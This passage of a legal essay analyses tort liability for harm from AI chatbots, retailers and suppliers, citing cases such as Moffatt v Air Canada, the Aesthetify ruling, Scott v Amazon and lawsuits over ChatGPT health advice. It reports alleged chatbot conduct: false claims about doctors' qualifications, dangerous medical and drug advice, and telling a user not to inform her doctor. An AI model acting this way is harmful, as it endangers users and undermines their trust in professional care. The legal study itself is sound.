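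In the taskforce's hospital example, an NHS Trust, which runs public hospitals, buys an AI diagnostic tool from an outside developer, and a defect in the tool harms a patient. The Trust may delegate the work of diagnosis but not its duty to the patient, so it remains answerable to the patient and cannot defend itself by blaming the developer. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech, old law part 2*, add that the Trust would probably seek a contribution from the developer afterwards. Mills & Reeve, another law firm, note that the consultation draft did not discuss such duties.

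Such duties are rare. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin trace their modern definition to *Woodland v. Essex County Council* (2013), in which the UK Supreme Court considered a school's responsibility for a swimming lesson it had contracted out. On their account, the organisation is liable if the contractor negligently performs a function that the organisation had taken on. The organisation guarantees that someone will take care, but not that the result will be good. If the diagnostic tool failed even though its developer had tested it thoroughly and the Trust had chosen and used it sensibly, the patient may have no claim under this rule.

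The nutrition company is unlikely to owe the guest a duty of this kind, because the guest has no relationship with the company and the user can close the app at any time. A hospital, by contrast, takes patients into its care, and they have little say in how it does its work. An online clinic that enrols patients and lets software manage their diets would be closer to the hospital.

Hospitals also have staff who can overrule the software. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) advises clinicians to record why they used a tool, what they asked it, and why they agreed with its output for that particular patient. A diet app has no clinician to keep such a record.

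### Blaming the chatbot or the contractor

Air Canada tried to deny responsibility for its chatbot's advice in a case brought by a customer, Jake Moffatt. He used the chatbot on the airline's website in November 2022, after his grandmother died. The chatbot's answer was that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the lower bereavement fare later. Another page of the website gave the real policy, which did not allow this. In February 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay him $650.88 in damages. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports the tribunal's finding that Air Canada owed chatbot users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

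Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal, as quoted by the Canadian law firm Lerners, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It called the argument remarkable and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also did not accept that Moffatt should have found the correct page, since he had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another.

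In a message to an email list for legal scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called this a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis of the problem. He is right, but the tribunal did not need to go deeper, because Air Canada's argument failed once it amounted to blaming the chatbot itself, which nobody can sue.

A German court heard a fuller version of the argument in 2026. The company Aesthetify offers cosmetic treatments, and its managing directors are doctors who go by "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". In April 2025, the chatbot on its website was asked whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It answered yes and offered an appointment, although neither had completed specialist training. A consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, demanded that the company promise to stop such statements. The company switched the chatbot off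 and added an instruction to answer neutrally and a filter for the German word for "specialist". It refused to sign the promise, so the association sued.

In its defence, the company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so no human had decided to make the statements. It also argued that nobody could tell whether the wording of the question, the training data or a missing safeguard had produced them. Finally, it pointed to a contractor, which it said had built and trained the chatbot using only accurate text from the company's website.

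The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected all of this after a hearing on 12 May 2026. It held that the chatbot was a technical tool and not a third party. Aesthetify had set the limits within which the chatbot worked, and the court found that it controlled the chatbot because it had easily corrected the answers after the complaint. It did not matter that the chatbot's process was opaque, because Germany's highest civil court had already attributed the output of an automatic contract generator to the business behind it. Nor did it matter that a contractor was involved, because German unfair competition law makes a business responsible for those it commissions.

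The judges added that Aesthetify would have lost even under a test of reasonable care, because patients were bound to ask about the doctors' qualifications and the law sets especially strict requirements for health care businesses. The company also argued that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. The court reasonably replied that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that Aesthetify would hardly have installed a chatbot if it expected its customers to distrust it.

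The ruling was not final in June 2026, when CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) recorded that the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that the two decisions may show courts in effect holding companies strictly liable for what chatbots say on their websites. That goes too far for injury cases. The Canadian tribunal found carelessness. The German court granted an injunction against misleading advertising and €260 in costs, and an injunction of that kind needs no proof of fault. Both chatbots were also wrong about their owners' own affairs, which the owners knew better than anyone. A diet app gives answers about chemistry and medicine, where its deployer might make an honest and even a reasonable mistake. (Recommending pool cleaner is not one.)

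An American court might limit the guest's use of the German argument about control. If the nutrition company installs a toxin filter the week after the poisoning, the Federal Rules of Evidence generally bar the guest from using the filter to prove carelessness, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make repairs. The guest could use the filter to prove that the company controlled the answers or that a filter was feasible, but only if the company disputed those points.

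### Health advice and the standard of a professional

A doctor must show the skill of a competent doctor, which is more than the care expected of a sensible layperson. Several plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT was practising medicine.

Bowen Wan, a Seattle woman with epilepsy, had taken anti-seizure medication for several years. When she learned that she was losing her job, she feared that trouble with her memory and speech would make it hard to find another, and she asked ChatGPT to help her reduce the medication. According to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026), her family alleges that ChatGPT drew up a schedule and later sped it up. They also allege that it described her symptoms as part of recovery and at one point advised her not to tell her doctor about the plan. According to her logs, she asked at least 158 questions about concerns with the reduction.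 In some replies ChatGPT told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, but in most it did not. She died on 12 February 2026, and a medical examiner found that the cause was sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. No court has yet decided whether the advice contributed to her death.

Sam Nelson, a college student, died of an accidental overdose on 31 May 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports that his parents sued on 12 May 2026. They allege that ChatGPT at first refused to advise him about drug use, but that an updated model began coaching him in 2024 and recommended a dangerous combination on the day he died. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said that the conversations took place on a version no longer available and that ChatGPT "is not a substitute for medical or mental health care". It also said it had continued to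 strengthen ChatGPT's responses with help from mental health experts.

Winters, the pastor, sued in July 2026. He had seen many doctors who, he says, largely dismissed his symptoms. In October 2024 he asked ChatGPT why part of his thigh went numb, and its answer included advice to see a healthcare provider. He alleges that such reminders became rarer as the conversations grew longer, and that ChatGPT later diagnosed a disorder of the nervous system and wrote a recovery plan. It allegedly advised him to stay in a recliner and to treat his dizzy spells as serious only after eight to ten more. On the morning of 13 July 2025, hours after ChatGPT had told him that a pain in his groin was "not something dangerous", he had a massive pulmonary embolism. His doctors thought his immobility had probably caused it.

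OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care is relevant to whether it invited people to rely on ChatGPT. But the statement is a poor defense if a court finds that ChatGPT told a patient to keep something from her doctor, because that advice contradicts it. The withdrawal of a model also doesn't settle whether OpenAI was careful while it was available. The parents' allegation that ChatGPT used to refuse such questions may do OpenAI more damage, since it suggests that a safer version was possible. They also allege that the advice went against the company's own safety metrics. Internal standards are useful evidence of what a company thought was feasible, but courts should not treat every breach of them as negligence, because that would give companies a reason to write lax standards.

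The plaintiffs' lawyers use more than one standard. In Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, one of the Nelson family's lawyers says that a licensed doctor who had done the same would face severe consequences. According to one claim in the Winters complaint, which some of the same lawyers wrote, a "reasonably prudent technology company" would have warned prominently that its medical advice could be wrong and restricted the use of its product for such advice.

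Another of Winters's claims relies on negligence per se, a doctrine that treats violating a safety statute as carelessness. California forbids practising medicine without a licence. Under the state's evidence code, a violator is presumed negligent if the violation caused the injury, the injury is of the kind the statute was meant to prevent, and the victim belongs to the group the statute protects. OpenAI would then have to prove it had acted with due care.

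This shortcut has weaknesses. Winters also relies on a newer statute against AI systems that imply they hold a medical licence, but according to his own complaint, it took effect on 1 January 2026, almost six months after his embolism. The older statute was in force, but it determines who may give medical advice and sets no standard for the advice itself. An unlicensed adviser can still be right. For this reason, New York's highest court refused in *Brown v. Shyne* (1926) to treat a chiropractor's lack of a medical licence as proof of negligence, though the state's legislature later changed the rule. It is also uncertain whether a company practises medicine when its software answers questions.

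The standard matters less in these three cases than the argument over it suggests. A sensible friend with no medical training would not encourage someone with epilepsy to hide a change of medication from her doctor, or tell a man with repeated dizzy spells to wait for eight more. If the allegations are true, ordinary care would probably have ruled out both of those answers and the one about the pool chemical.

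A professional standard would make a difference where a lay person wouldn't see the danger. Suppose the nutrition app had recommended a supermarket salt substitute containing potassium, which is safe for most people but can be dangerous for someone with kidney disease. Unlike a neighbour, a competent dietitian would know to ask about kidney disease before recommending it. An app that presents itself as a dietitian, asks for a medical history and writes a plan should have to ask too, because it has invited its users to go without a dietitian. It would be harsh to demand the same of a general chatbot that answers a single question about what salt substitutes contain. If every such answer had to meet a clinician's standard, companies would refuse many questions that they now answer usefully, including some from people who can't afford a dietitian.

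General chatbots are becoming more like the dietitian, however. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 "to support, not replace, medical care" (quoted in the Winters complaint). The launch will make it harder for OpenAI to describe medical questions as a use it didn't intend.

### Knowledge of a dangerous user

In all these cases the company's own software gave the advice. A company that learns a user may hurt someone and does nothing is more like the passer-by who notices the hole, and the law usually imposes a duty to act only where there is a special relationship.

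The leading American case is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar told the staff treating him at a University of California hospital that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They notified the campus police, who questioned him, found him rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. He killed her, and her parents sued. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the potential victim. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 states that now require therapists to warn or protect and 17 that permit them to, which leaves four with neither rule.

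Lior asks whether AI companies should owe something similar, because of the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia. OpenAI suspended an 18-year-old's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over disturbing conversations. Its staff considered telling the authorities but decided against it because the content did not meet the company's threshold of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. On 10 February 2026 the same person carried out the shooting, in which nine people died, including the attacker. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, suggested that OpenAI may have had the opportunity to prevent it.

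The case for a duty is that OpenAI had already done the difficult part. Its software had flagged the account, and people had read the conversations and thought them serious enough to close the account. Calling the police would have taken little effort, and the possible victims had no way to protect themselves. Lior adds that such a duty would let courts examine what the company's staff knew and did, without first deciding whether a chatbot is a product or why it produced a particular sentence.

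She also argues that the duty is easier to justify for AI companies than for therapists, because the companies owe their users less confidentiality. This is her weakest argument, because a lack of legal protection for a conversation is a weak reason to send it to the police. People tell chatbots about their marriages, illnesses and legal troubles, and many probably expect privacy whether or not the law protects it.

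Lior takes the objections seriously. Even trained therapists are bad at predicting violence, and a company's reviewers have less training and have never met the user. Unlike Poddar, people who talk to a chatbot about violence often don't name a victim. A broad duty could also turn AI companies into a surveillance service for governments, with access to the private thoughts of millions of people.

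False alarms are a serious problem, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and 100 of them are planning an attack. The company's software flags 90 of the 100, and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 of the other users. That produces about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged users is planning an attack. If human reviewers then dismiss 95% of the false alarms and keep 80% of the real ones, the police receive about 570 names, and about one in eight (72) belongs to an attacker. Many people would accept that rate for a threat of murder, though the police would visit about 500 innocent users, and 28 attackers would go unreported.

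The figures support a narrow duty better than a broad one. A company could owe a duty to act when its reviewers have concluded that a user poses a serious danger to others, but not a duty to search every conversation for signs of danger. Even the narrow duty would not clearly have covered Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI's staff had concluded that the danger did not meet their threshold. The families would have to argue that the threshold was unreasonable. *Tarasoff* allows such an argument against therapists, who are liable for dangers they should have recognised, but courts can judge a therapist by the standards of other therapists, and reviewers of chatbot conversations have no established professional standards.

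A company could avoid a duty that depends on actual knowledge by not reviewing conversations at all. Lior expects courts to reject such wilful blindness now that serious harm has plainly occurred. They would then ask what the company should have known, and a narrow duty would start to widen. A statute could avoid some of this by specifying what a company must review and when it must report, which judges can't do very well when deciding one case at a time.

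A company can also take care without reporting a user to the police. It can close an account, stop a conversation or contact someone the user has named in advance, and a mistake then does less damage than a mistaken police report. In *Gavalas v. Google*, a wrongful death suit filed in March 2026, a father alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot encouraged his son to take his own life. According to Lior, the complaint alleges that the son's account was flagged 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content and that Google never restricted it. The father may not need to rely on *Tarasoff*. If the chatbot's own words helped to create the danger, Google owed ordinary care from the start, and the 38 flags are evidence of how much it knew.

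## The responsibility of retailers and other suppliers

A retailer's liability depends on its own part in the harm. It may sell a defective product, sell a sound one to somebody who will misuse it, or give the advice itself through its own chatbot. The shop that sold the tub of pool chemical never saw the app's answer, so the guest can't blame the shop for bad advice.

### Selling a defective product

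Under the traditional American rule, a grocer who sells a sealed jar containing a splinter of glass is strictly liable to a person who swallows the glass, even though no grocer could have seen it. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), a case about a car dealer, the California Supreme Court gave three reasons for holding retailers liable. The shop may be the only business the injured person can practically sue. The shop can also press the manufacturer to make safer goods, and the two can settle in their contracts who finally bears the cost.

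Many states have since relaxed the rule with innocent-seller statutes, which shield retailers "to varying degrees", according to Law360's *Retailers Must Navigate State Innocent-Seller Law Patchwork*. A typical statute releases a shop that did not know of the defect, as long as the injured person can still recover from the manufacturer. In England, a shop can usually avoid strict liability by naming the producer or its own supplier when asked.

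An online marketplace can also argue that it was never the seller. Angela Bolger bought a laptop battery on Amazon in August 2016 for $12.30. The listing named the seller as "E-Life", a name used by a company called Lenoge. Amazon stored the battery, took her payment, kept $4.87 in fees and shipped the battery in its own packaging. Some months later the battery exploded, and she spent two weeks in hospital with burns. The trial court gave Amazon summary judgment, but the California Court of Appeal reversed in *Bolger v. Amazon.com, LLC* (2020) and held that Amazon could be strictly liable.

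The judges found that all the reasons in *Vandermark* applied. Lenoge had not appeared in court, and serving papers on another defendant in China might have taken two or three years. Amazon could demand safety certificates from sellers, and its contract already required sellers to cover its losses. Before Bolger's laptop battery exploded, Amazon had blocked Lenoge after a cluster of safety reports about its batteries, but it did not warn Bolger until months after she had sued.

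Another panel of the California Court of Appeal followed *Bolger* in *Loomis v. Amazon* (2021), which concerned a hoverboard. Etemad and Kilger (2026), in *Platform Liability Is Expanding*, read *Loomis* as extending liability further, because it was enough that Amazon took the order and payment and passed the order up the supply chain.

Other states are divided. According to the Consumer Federation of America (2025), New York and Wisconsin side with California, while Arizona, Texas and Minnesota do not. The Texas Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that a business is a seller only if it has held title to the product, which Amazon had not. An Ohio case, listed in CaseyGerry's *Key Online Marketplace Product Liability Litigation*, is closer to the dinner party. A teenager died from a powder that a friend had bought on Amazon and given to him, and Ohio's Supreme Court ruled that Amazon was not the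 seller.

Minnesota may yet hold Amazon strictly liable for goods that other companies sell on its site. Bongat's *Amazon faces strict liability test after defective battery sparks $3.9M fire* reports that an insurer sued Amazon after a replacement phone battery from a Chinese seller led to a $3.9 million fire. The trial judge predicted that Minnesota's courts would not hold Amazon strictly liable. On 27 April 2026 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, referred the question to the Minnesota Supreme Court because guessing the answer would have meant "wading into murky waters", as quoted in Mealey's *8th Circuit Certifies Question In Insurer's Strict Liability Suit Against Amazon* (2026). RILA's *Berkley Regional Insurance Company v. Amazon et al* (2026) summarises a brief that retailers filed in August against strict liability for marketplaces that store and ship other companies' goods.

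California's position is stronger when the marketplace stores and ships the goods, because who holds title to a battery has little to do with who could have stopped its sale. Amazon's staff can't look inside every battery, but that doesn't distinguish them from the grocer, who couldn't look inside the jar. The case for strict liability is weaker when a website only connects buyers with sellers.

The revised EU directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes some suppliers liable under certain conditions. A marketplace that looks like the seller to an ordinary consumer is liable if it fails to identify a responsible business in the EU within a month of being asked. A company that stores and ships goods can be liable when there is no manufacturer, importer or authorised representative in the EU.

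Morningstar's *Judge Dismisses Amazon Challenge to Consumer Product Safety Commission Orders* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Maryland granted the US Consumer Product Safety Commission summary judgment on 24 November 2026 in Amazon's challenge to its orders. The orders cover more than 400,000 hazardous products that Amazon had distributed for other sellers. They concern Amazon's duties to the regulator and do not determine whether it must compensate anyone injured.

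### Selling a sound product to someone who will misuse it

A kitchen knife isn't defective just because it can kill, and neither is a tub of pool chemical that contains what its label lists. A shop that sells such products is normally liable only if it was careless about whom it sold to or what warnings it gave.

Under section 390 of the Second Restatement, negligent entrustment covers anyone who supplies a thing to a person they have reason to know is likely to use it dangerously because of "youth, inexperience, or otherwise". Lending a car to a drunk friend is an example. In *Bernethy v. Walt Failor's* (1982), the Washington Supreme Court applied this rule to a gun shop whose owner had given a gun and ammunition to a visibly drunk man, who left and shot someone.

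Section 388 sets a different condition for the duty to warn. A supplier must take care to warn of a danger it knows about if it has no reason to believe that users will realise the danger themselves. A shop needn't warn that knives are sharp, and it can ordinarily assume that nobody will add pool chemicals to food. It could no longer assume this if it learned that an app was recommending it.

Both doctrines depend on notice, meaning what the seller knew or had reason to know. Notice may concern the buyer, as when a customer is drunk or a child, or the product, as when complaints show that customers keep misusing it in the same way. The buyer's age is the easiest basis for notice to use, because legislatures have already decided who is too young to buy alcohol. Blevins (2026), in *Alabama Supreme Court upholds $900,000 verdict against Walmart*, describes a case in which Walmart sold alcohol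 to an underage buyer before a fatal crash. The buyer was 20 and had used a fake licence. Walmart was still liable because its employee should have spotted the fake, according to Fisher (2026), in *Walmart fooled by fake ID, must pay $900K in fatal DUI case*.

An online shop can't see whether a customer is drunk, but it keeps order histories, reviews and messages to customer service. Order histories are the hardest of these to interpret, because somebody who buys a pool chemical and a new saucepan together may have an ordinary use for each.

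### *Scott v. Amazon*

Four people aged 17 to 27 died by suicide in 2020 and 2021 after buying the same chemical on Amazon. Their families sued for negligence in Washington State. An intermediate court dismissed the claims because it found suicide to be a superseding cause. The state's Supreme Court reversed on 19 February 2026. Justice Whitener (2026) wrote the main opinion in *Scott v. Amazon.com, Inc*, and all nine justices agreed that the claims could continue. Reuters reported that Amazon disputes the ruling. The case is still at the pleading stage, so the allegations remain unproven.

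The families allege that Amazon had many kinds of notice:

- Bereaved parents had contacted its customer service since 2018.
- One-star reviews from grieving relatives described the suicides, and Amazon deleted them.
- The Food and Drug Administration wrote to Amazon in March 2021, and members of Congress also warned it.
- Two other marketplaces removed the chemical in 2019 and 2020, and one of Amazon's own suppliers later withdrew it.
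- Amazon restricted sales in other countries, but in the United States it did not even check buyers' ages.

They also allege that the chemical had no household use at the purity Amazon sold, and that Amazon's software recommended other products to go with it that would help in a suicide.

Whitener reasoned that everyone in Washington, including companies that sell things, must take reasonable care to avoid the foreseeable consequences of their acts. A jury would decide whether suicide was a foreseeable consequence of these sales. Amazon argued that the danger was obvious and that the buyers had misused the product. The court replied that Amazon could raise misuse as a defence later, but that misuse did not remove its duty of care.

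On causation, Amazon relied on a 1930 case in which a man badly injured by a taxi later died by suicide. The court had refused to hold the taxi company liable for his death unless he had acted in delirium or on an uncontrollable impulse. Whitener distinguished that case by citing a 1971 case about a hospital that knew a patient was at risk of suicide. Careful driving is meant to prevent collisions, whereas the hospital's care was meant to prevent what happened to the patient. The families allege that Amazon, like the hospital, knew of the risk beforehand. Suicide was therefore not automatically a superseding cause, though a jury could still find that it was.

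Lawyers at Reed Smith, a firm that defends product manufacturers, call the decision "palpably wrong". They point out that the hospital knew its patient, while Amazon knew only that some of its many customers were in danger. The buyers had researched what they were doing, so the firm believes that only a ban, not a warning, could have stopped them. It argues that bans should be left to legislatures.

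The objection to warnings has some force, but a shop can take measures well short of a ban, such as refusing to sell to minors or selling only to businesses and laboratories. It doesn't need to know which customer is at risk to do this. The four buyers may also have been less determined than Reed Smith supposes. Justice Mungia's concurring opinion records allegations that all of them tried to get help or otherwise showed that they wanted to stop the poisoning.

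Amazon also asked how much misuse a shop must hear about before it has to stop selling a product. In a hypothetical example, a shop sells 100,000 kitchen knives a year, and one buyer stabs somebody. It also sends 500 bottles of a laboratory chemical to private homes, and ten of those buyers use it to kill themselves. Restricting the knives would inconvenience 100,000 people to prevent one crime. Restricting the chemical would prevent at most 490 other sales, most of them to people who had little use for it. No single frequency of misuse triggers the duty, because a court must weigh the misuse against the burden a restriction would place on everyone else, as juries do in ordinary negligence cases.

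EPIC's *Washington Supreme Court Allows “Suicide Kit” Lawsuit Against Amazon to Proceed* (2026) describes a more ambitious argument. EPIC, a privacy group, told the court that Amazon collects so much customer data that it cannot credibly deny knowing which customers are vulnerable. This may be true, but it is odd for a privacy group to suggest a duty that a shop could meet by studying its customers more closely. Restricting the product protects people without requiring the shop to study them.

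Other courts have already disagreed about the issue in *Scott*. On 12 March 2026 the Ninth Circuit, in *McCarthy v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2026), revived a similar lawsuit by two other families. The decision is not a precedent, but the judges concluded that in Washington a careless seller can be liable even if the product had no defect. They also thought a fuller warning about the poison's effects might have dissuaded one of the buyers, who had rejected other methods as too painful. The trial judge had ruled that Section 230 barred a claim about the deleted reviews, and the families did not appeal that ruling. The reviews should still be usable as evidence of what Amazon knew.

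By contrast, the Alabama Supreme Court held that families could not sue an Alabama company that had once sold the same chemical, Fisher reported on 3 December.

### The shield for gun sellers

In the United States, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (2005) bars most civil lawsuits against gun manufacturers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their products. Exceptions include negligent entrustment and knowing violations of the laws on selling or marketing guns.

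In June 2012 Janet Delana telephoned a gun shop in Missouri and begged the manager not to sell a gun to her daughter, who was severely mentally ill. Two days later the shop sold the daughter a pistol, and she killed her father with it that day. In *Delana v. CED Sales* (2016), the Missouri Supreme Court held that the federal Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act barred Delana's ordinary negligence claim but allowed her claim for negligent entrustment, which is one of the Act's exceptions.

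The Act therefore preserves a claim based on what the shop knew about a particular buyer but removes most claims based on what it knew about its customers in general. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim of the second kind, brought by Mexico. Mexico alleged that American gun makers knew certain dealers were supplying traffickers and kept selling through them. The Court held that this did not plausibly show that the makers had aided the dealers' crimes. The *Scott* families rely heavily on what the seller knew about its customers in general, so an equivalent claim over shootings would probably fail.

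No comparable law protects shops that sell pool chemicals. This difference is defensible, because the usual argument for the Act is that lawsuits could drive a lawful and constitutionally protected trade out of business, and there is no constitutional right to buy pool chemicals.

### Shops that give the advice

A retailer that offers a chatbot is also a deployer and owes the same care as any other deployer. In August 2023, the New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave drew brief public attention for a meal planner that used an OpenAI model to suggest recipes for customers' leftovers. When people entered cleaning products, it suggested a drink that would have given off a poisonous gas. A spokesperson quoted in the Guardian regretted that "a small minority" had used the tool inappropriately. The site warned that no human had reviewed the recipes.

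The company had a point about misuse, because people who type cleaning products into a meal planner are mostly testing it. But a supermarket's database already separates food from cleaning products, so the company could easily have checked each ingredient against its own catalogue. An independent app has to build or buy such a list.

Advice from the seller also changes the guest's legal position, because it can become part of the sale. Suppose the user had asked the shop's own assistant for something to replace table salt, and it had recommended the tub. Ayanian notes that courts have held Amazon strictly liable for distributing tangible goods, not for its software. Here the product is tangible, and the shop has supplied instructions for using it. A tub whose label recommended it for soup would plainly be defective, and it shouldn't matter much that the recommendation appeared beside the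 order button instead.

The guest could also rely on the law of sales. A seller's statement of fact about its goods can be an express warranty, a promise that can be enforced without proving carelessness. The Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every American state has adopted in some form, offers states a provision that extends such warranties to guests in the buyer's home who could reasonably be expected to consume the goods. This provision fits the poisoned guest's case better than almost anything in the law of AI.

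Automatic recommendations fall between selling and advising. In *Scott*, Justice González wrote in a concurring opinion that "Algorithms are not neutral", and saw no difference between recommending the chemical alongside other aids to suicide and putting them together on a shelf. He thought a jury could find Amazon reckless or worse if the families prove that it made such recommendations. The comparison works because the software allegedly responded to what customers viewed and bought, so it may have picked up a deadly pattern that no one at Amazon chose. A company that sells through such software should check what it has learned to recommend.

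It is harder to hold a retailer responsible for AI-written books. In August 2023 the New York Mycological Society warned about foraging guides on Amazon that seemed to be written by AI, and journalists found several whose authorship was doubtful. Some gave dangerous advice, such as identifying mushrooms by taste. Amazon removed some of the books. It was acting as a bookseller and had not deployed the AI that wrote them, so it could rely on *Winter*, the 1991 mushroom-guide ruling.

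That precedent applies less well to these guides, because the judges wanted to protect people who share what they know, and an invented author has no knowledge to share. Still, a bookseller can't check every identification in every guide. A negligence claim would be more reasonable if Amazon had kept promoting a book after receiving a specific complaint about it, although Amazon might then invoke Section 230.

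### What the shop and the AI company could each know

The families in *Scott* sued Amazon, and the Raine family sued OpenAI and its chief executive, so neither case requires a jury to compare a seller with an AI company. The salt example does require that comparison if we assume again that the shop has no chatbot and the user got the advice from the nutrition app.

The app received the most important fact, that the user wanted something to eat. The shop saw only an ordinary order for one tub. The customer might have owned a pool, so the shop had no reason to ask whether the chemical would be used in food. But the shop knew the exact product, its strength and its safety instructions, while the app may have produced only the name of a chemical. The shop also knew that the tub had been sold and where it was going. The developer and the deployer would not normally learn whether anybody had followed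 the advice.

The shop can also learn things after the sale that the AI companies can't. A customer might write in a review that the chemical tasted foul, or ask on the product page how much to use in bread. If the app's answers contain links, the shop might see in its records that 40 people came from a diet app to buy a pool product. A competent shop should investigate any one of these. It could easily put a notice on the page that the product is poisonous and not a salt substitute, and tell the app's owner.

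Without such signs, the guest's claim against the shop is weak. The tub was not defective unless its label was inadequate, nothing suggested that the user was likely to misuse it, and the danger of eating it was obvious to anyone who had not consulted the app. If the shop had received three such reviews and ignored them, the guest would have a reasonable claim for failure to warn, but would still have to show that a notice would have changed the user's mind.

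This division of knowledge may not last. In September 2025 OpenAI began letting American users buy goods from Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT. A company that both answers the customer's question and takes the order can know that the customer wants food and that the product is poisonous. It would find it very hard to argue that it couldn't have connected those facts.

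## Proving that the advice was a cause of the harm

All four steps in the salt example pass the but-for test, because the guest would have stayed well if any one of them had not happened. The test therefore identifies causes without ranking them. The shop's sale was as necessary to the harm as the app's recommendation, so if the shop escapes liability, it is because the shop was not careless.

The guest must also show that a company's carelessness, and not just its involvement, probably made a difference. Because the guest only has to prove this is probable, but must prove at least that much, the test is all or nothing. In the earlier invented figures, an automatic check would have caught 95 of every 100 dangerous answers, so it would very likely have caught the one this user received. If the best affordable check caught only 40 in 100, the guest would normally get no compensation, even though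 a careful deployer would have spared 40 of every 100 victims. Many American states soften this rule in medical cases by letting patients claim compensation for a lost chance of recovery. England's highest court refused to do so in 2005.

A claimant often has to prove several causal links. Suppose it is 70% likely that a check would have blocked the answer, and 70% likely that the user would then have cooked something harmless. If the two are independent, the chance of both is only 49%. Jurors rarely multiply probabilities like this, but a defence lawyer can still help their case considerably by raising moderate doubt about each link.

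### The same advice was a search away

The deployer may argue that the user could have found the same bad advice with a web search. This is often true, but it usually doesn't show that the harm would have happened anyway. Without the app's advice, the user would have poisoned the guest only if they had looked for the advice elsewhere, found it, believed it and acted on it. Imagine 100 users who ask the app the salt question and get no answer. Sixty of them turn to a search engine, six of those come across a page that recommends the pool chemical, and two trust it enough to cook with it. All 100 could have searched for the advice, but only two would have served the dinner anyway. The defence is much stronger if the user had already decided to use the chemical and asked the app only for a recipe.

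The defence also assumes that a careful app would have given no answer. A careful answer might instead have warned that pool chemicals are poisonous, and a user who has read that warning is less likely to believe a web page that says otherwise. The deployer could also point to a rival app that would have given the same bad advice. If the rival runs on the same model, this may help the deployer but not the developer, because a careful developer would have corrected the answers in both apps.

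*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford, describes a randomised trial that compared chatbots with people's usual sources of health information. The trial ran from August to October 2024 with 1,298 British adults. Participants read medical scenarios written by doctors, such as one about a student with a sudden, very severe headache. They chose a course of action on a five-point scale, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three groups each used a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or their own knowledge. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group.

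When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

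This trial measured an average over good and bad answers. If a chatbot saves five people in every hundred from a mistake and leads five others to make one, the average stays the same, even though the chatbot has caused five mistakes. A deployer could cite the trial to argue that access to a chatbot makes little difference to what people do, but the guest's claim concerns a user who received a dangerous answer, and the trial did not compare such users with people who searched.

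The trial creates a different problem for the guest, because it suggests that people often don't take up what a chatbot tells them. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of the conversations or slightly more, but participants left roughly half of those suggestions out of their final answers. A court therefore can't assume that a user followed an answer just because the chatbot gave it.

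Bean and colleagues tested models from 2024. Current models know far more medicine, but the researchers doubted that better knowledge alone would help users much. In 16 of the 30 conversations they read closely, the user's first message left out information that the model needed. A newer model that asks better questions might therefore close some of the gap. Trained users can struggle too. In an earlier experiment that the researchers cite, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and worse than the AI did alone.

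### When the user read both

The but-for test works less well if the user had actually read a web page with the same advice before ordering the tub. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) represents such cases as equations, using the example of a forest fire that lightning and a dropped match might start. For the salt example, let A be 1 if the app recommends the chemical, W be 1 if the web page does, and H be 1 if the guest falls ill.

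Some people act on advice only after seeing it twice. For them, removing either the app or the page would prevent the harm, so both sources pass the but-for test. Other people would act on either source alone. For them, removing only the app or only the page would change nothing, because the other source would remain. Both sources then fail the test, and it seems that neither one's advice caused the guest's poisoning. Courts have several ways to avoid this result.

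California courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. The state's Supreme Court preferred this wording in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), a case about a 12-year-old boy who drowned on an outing with another family. After a confusing instruction about "proximate cause", the jury had found that the family was careless but that their carelessness did not cause his death. Ayanian cites the case because he expects the lawsuits over deaths after chatbot conversations to depend on causation.

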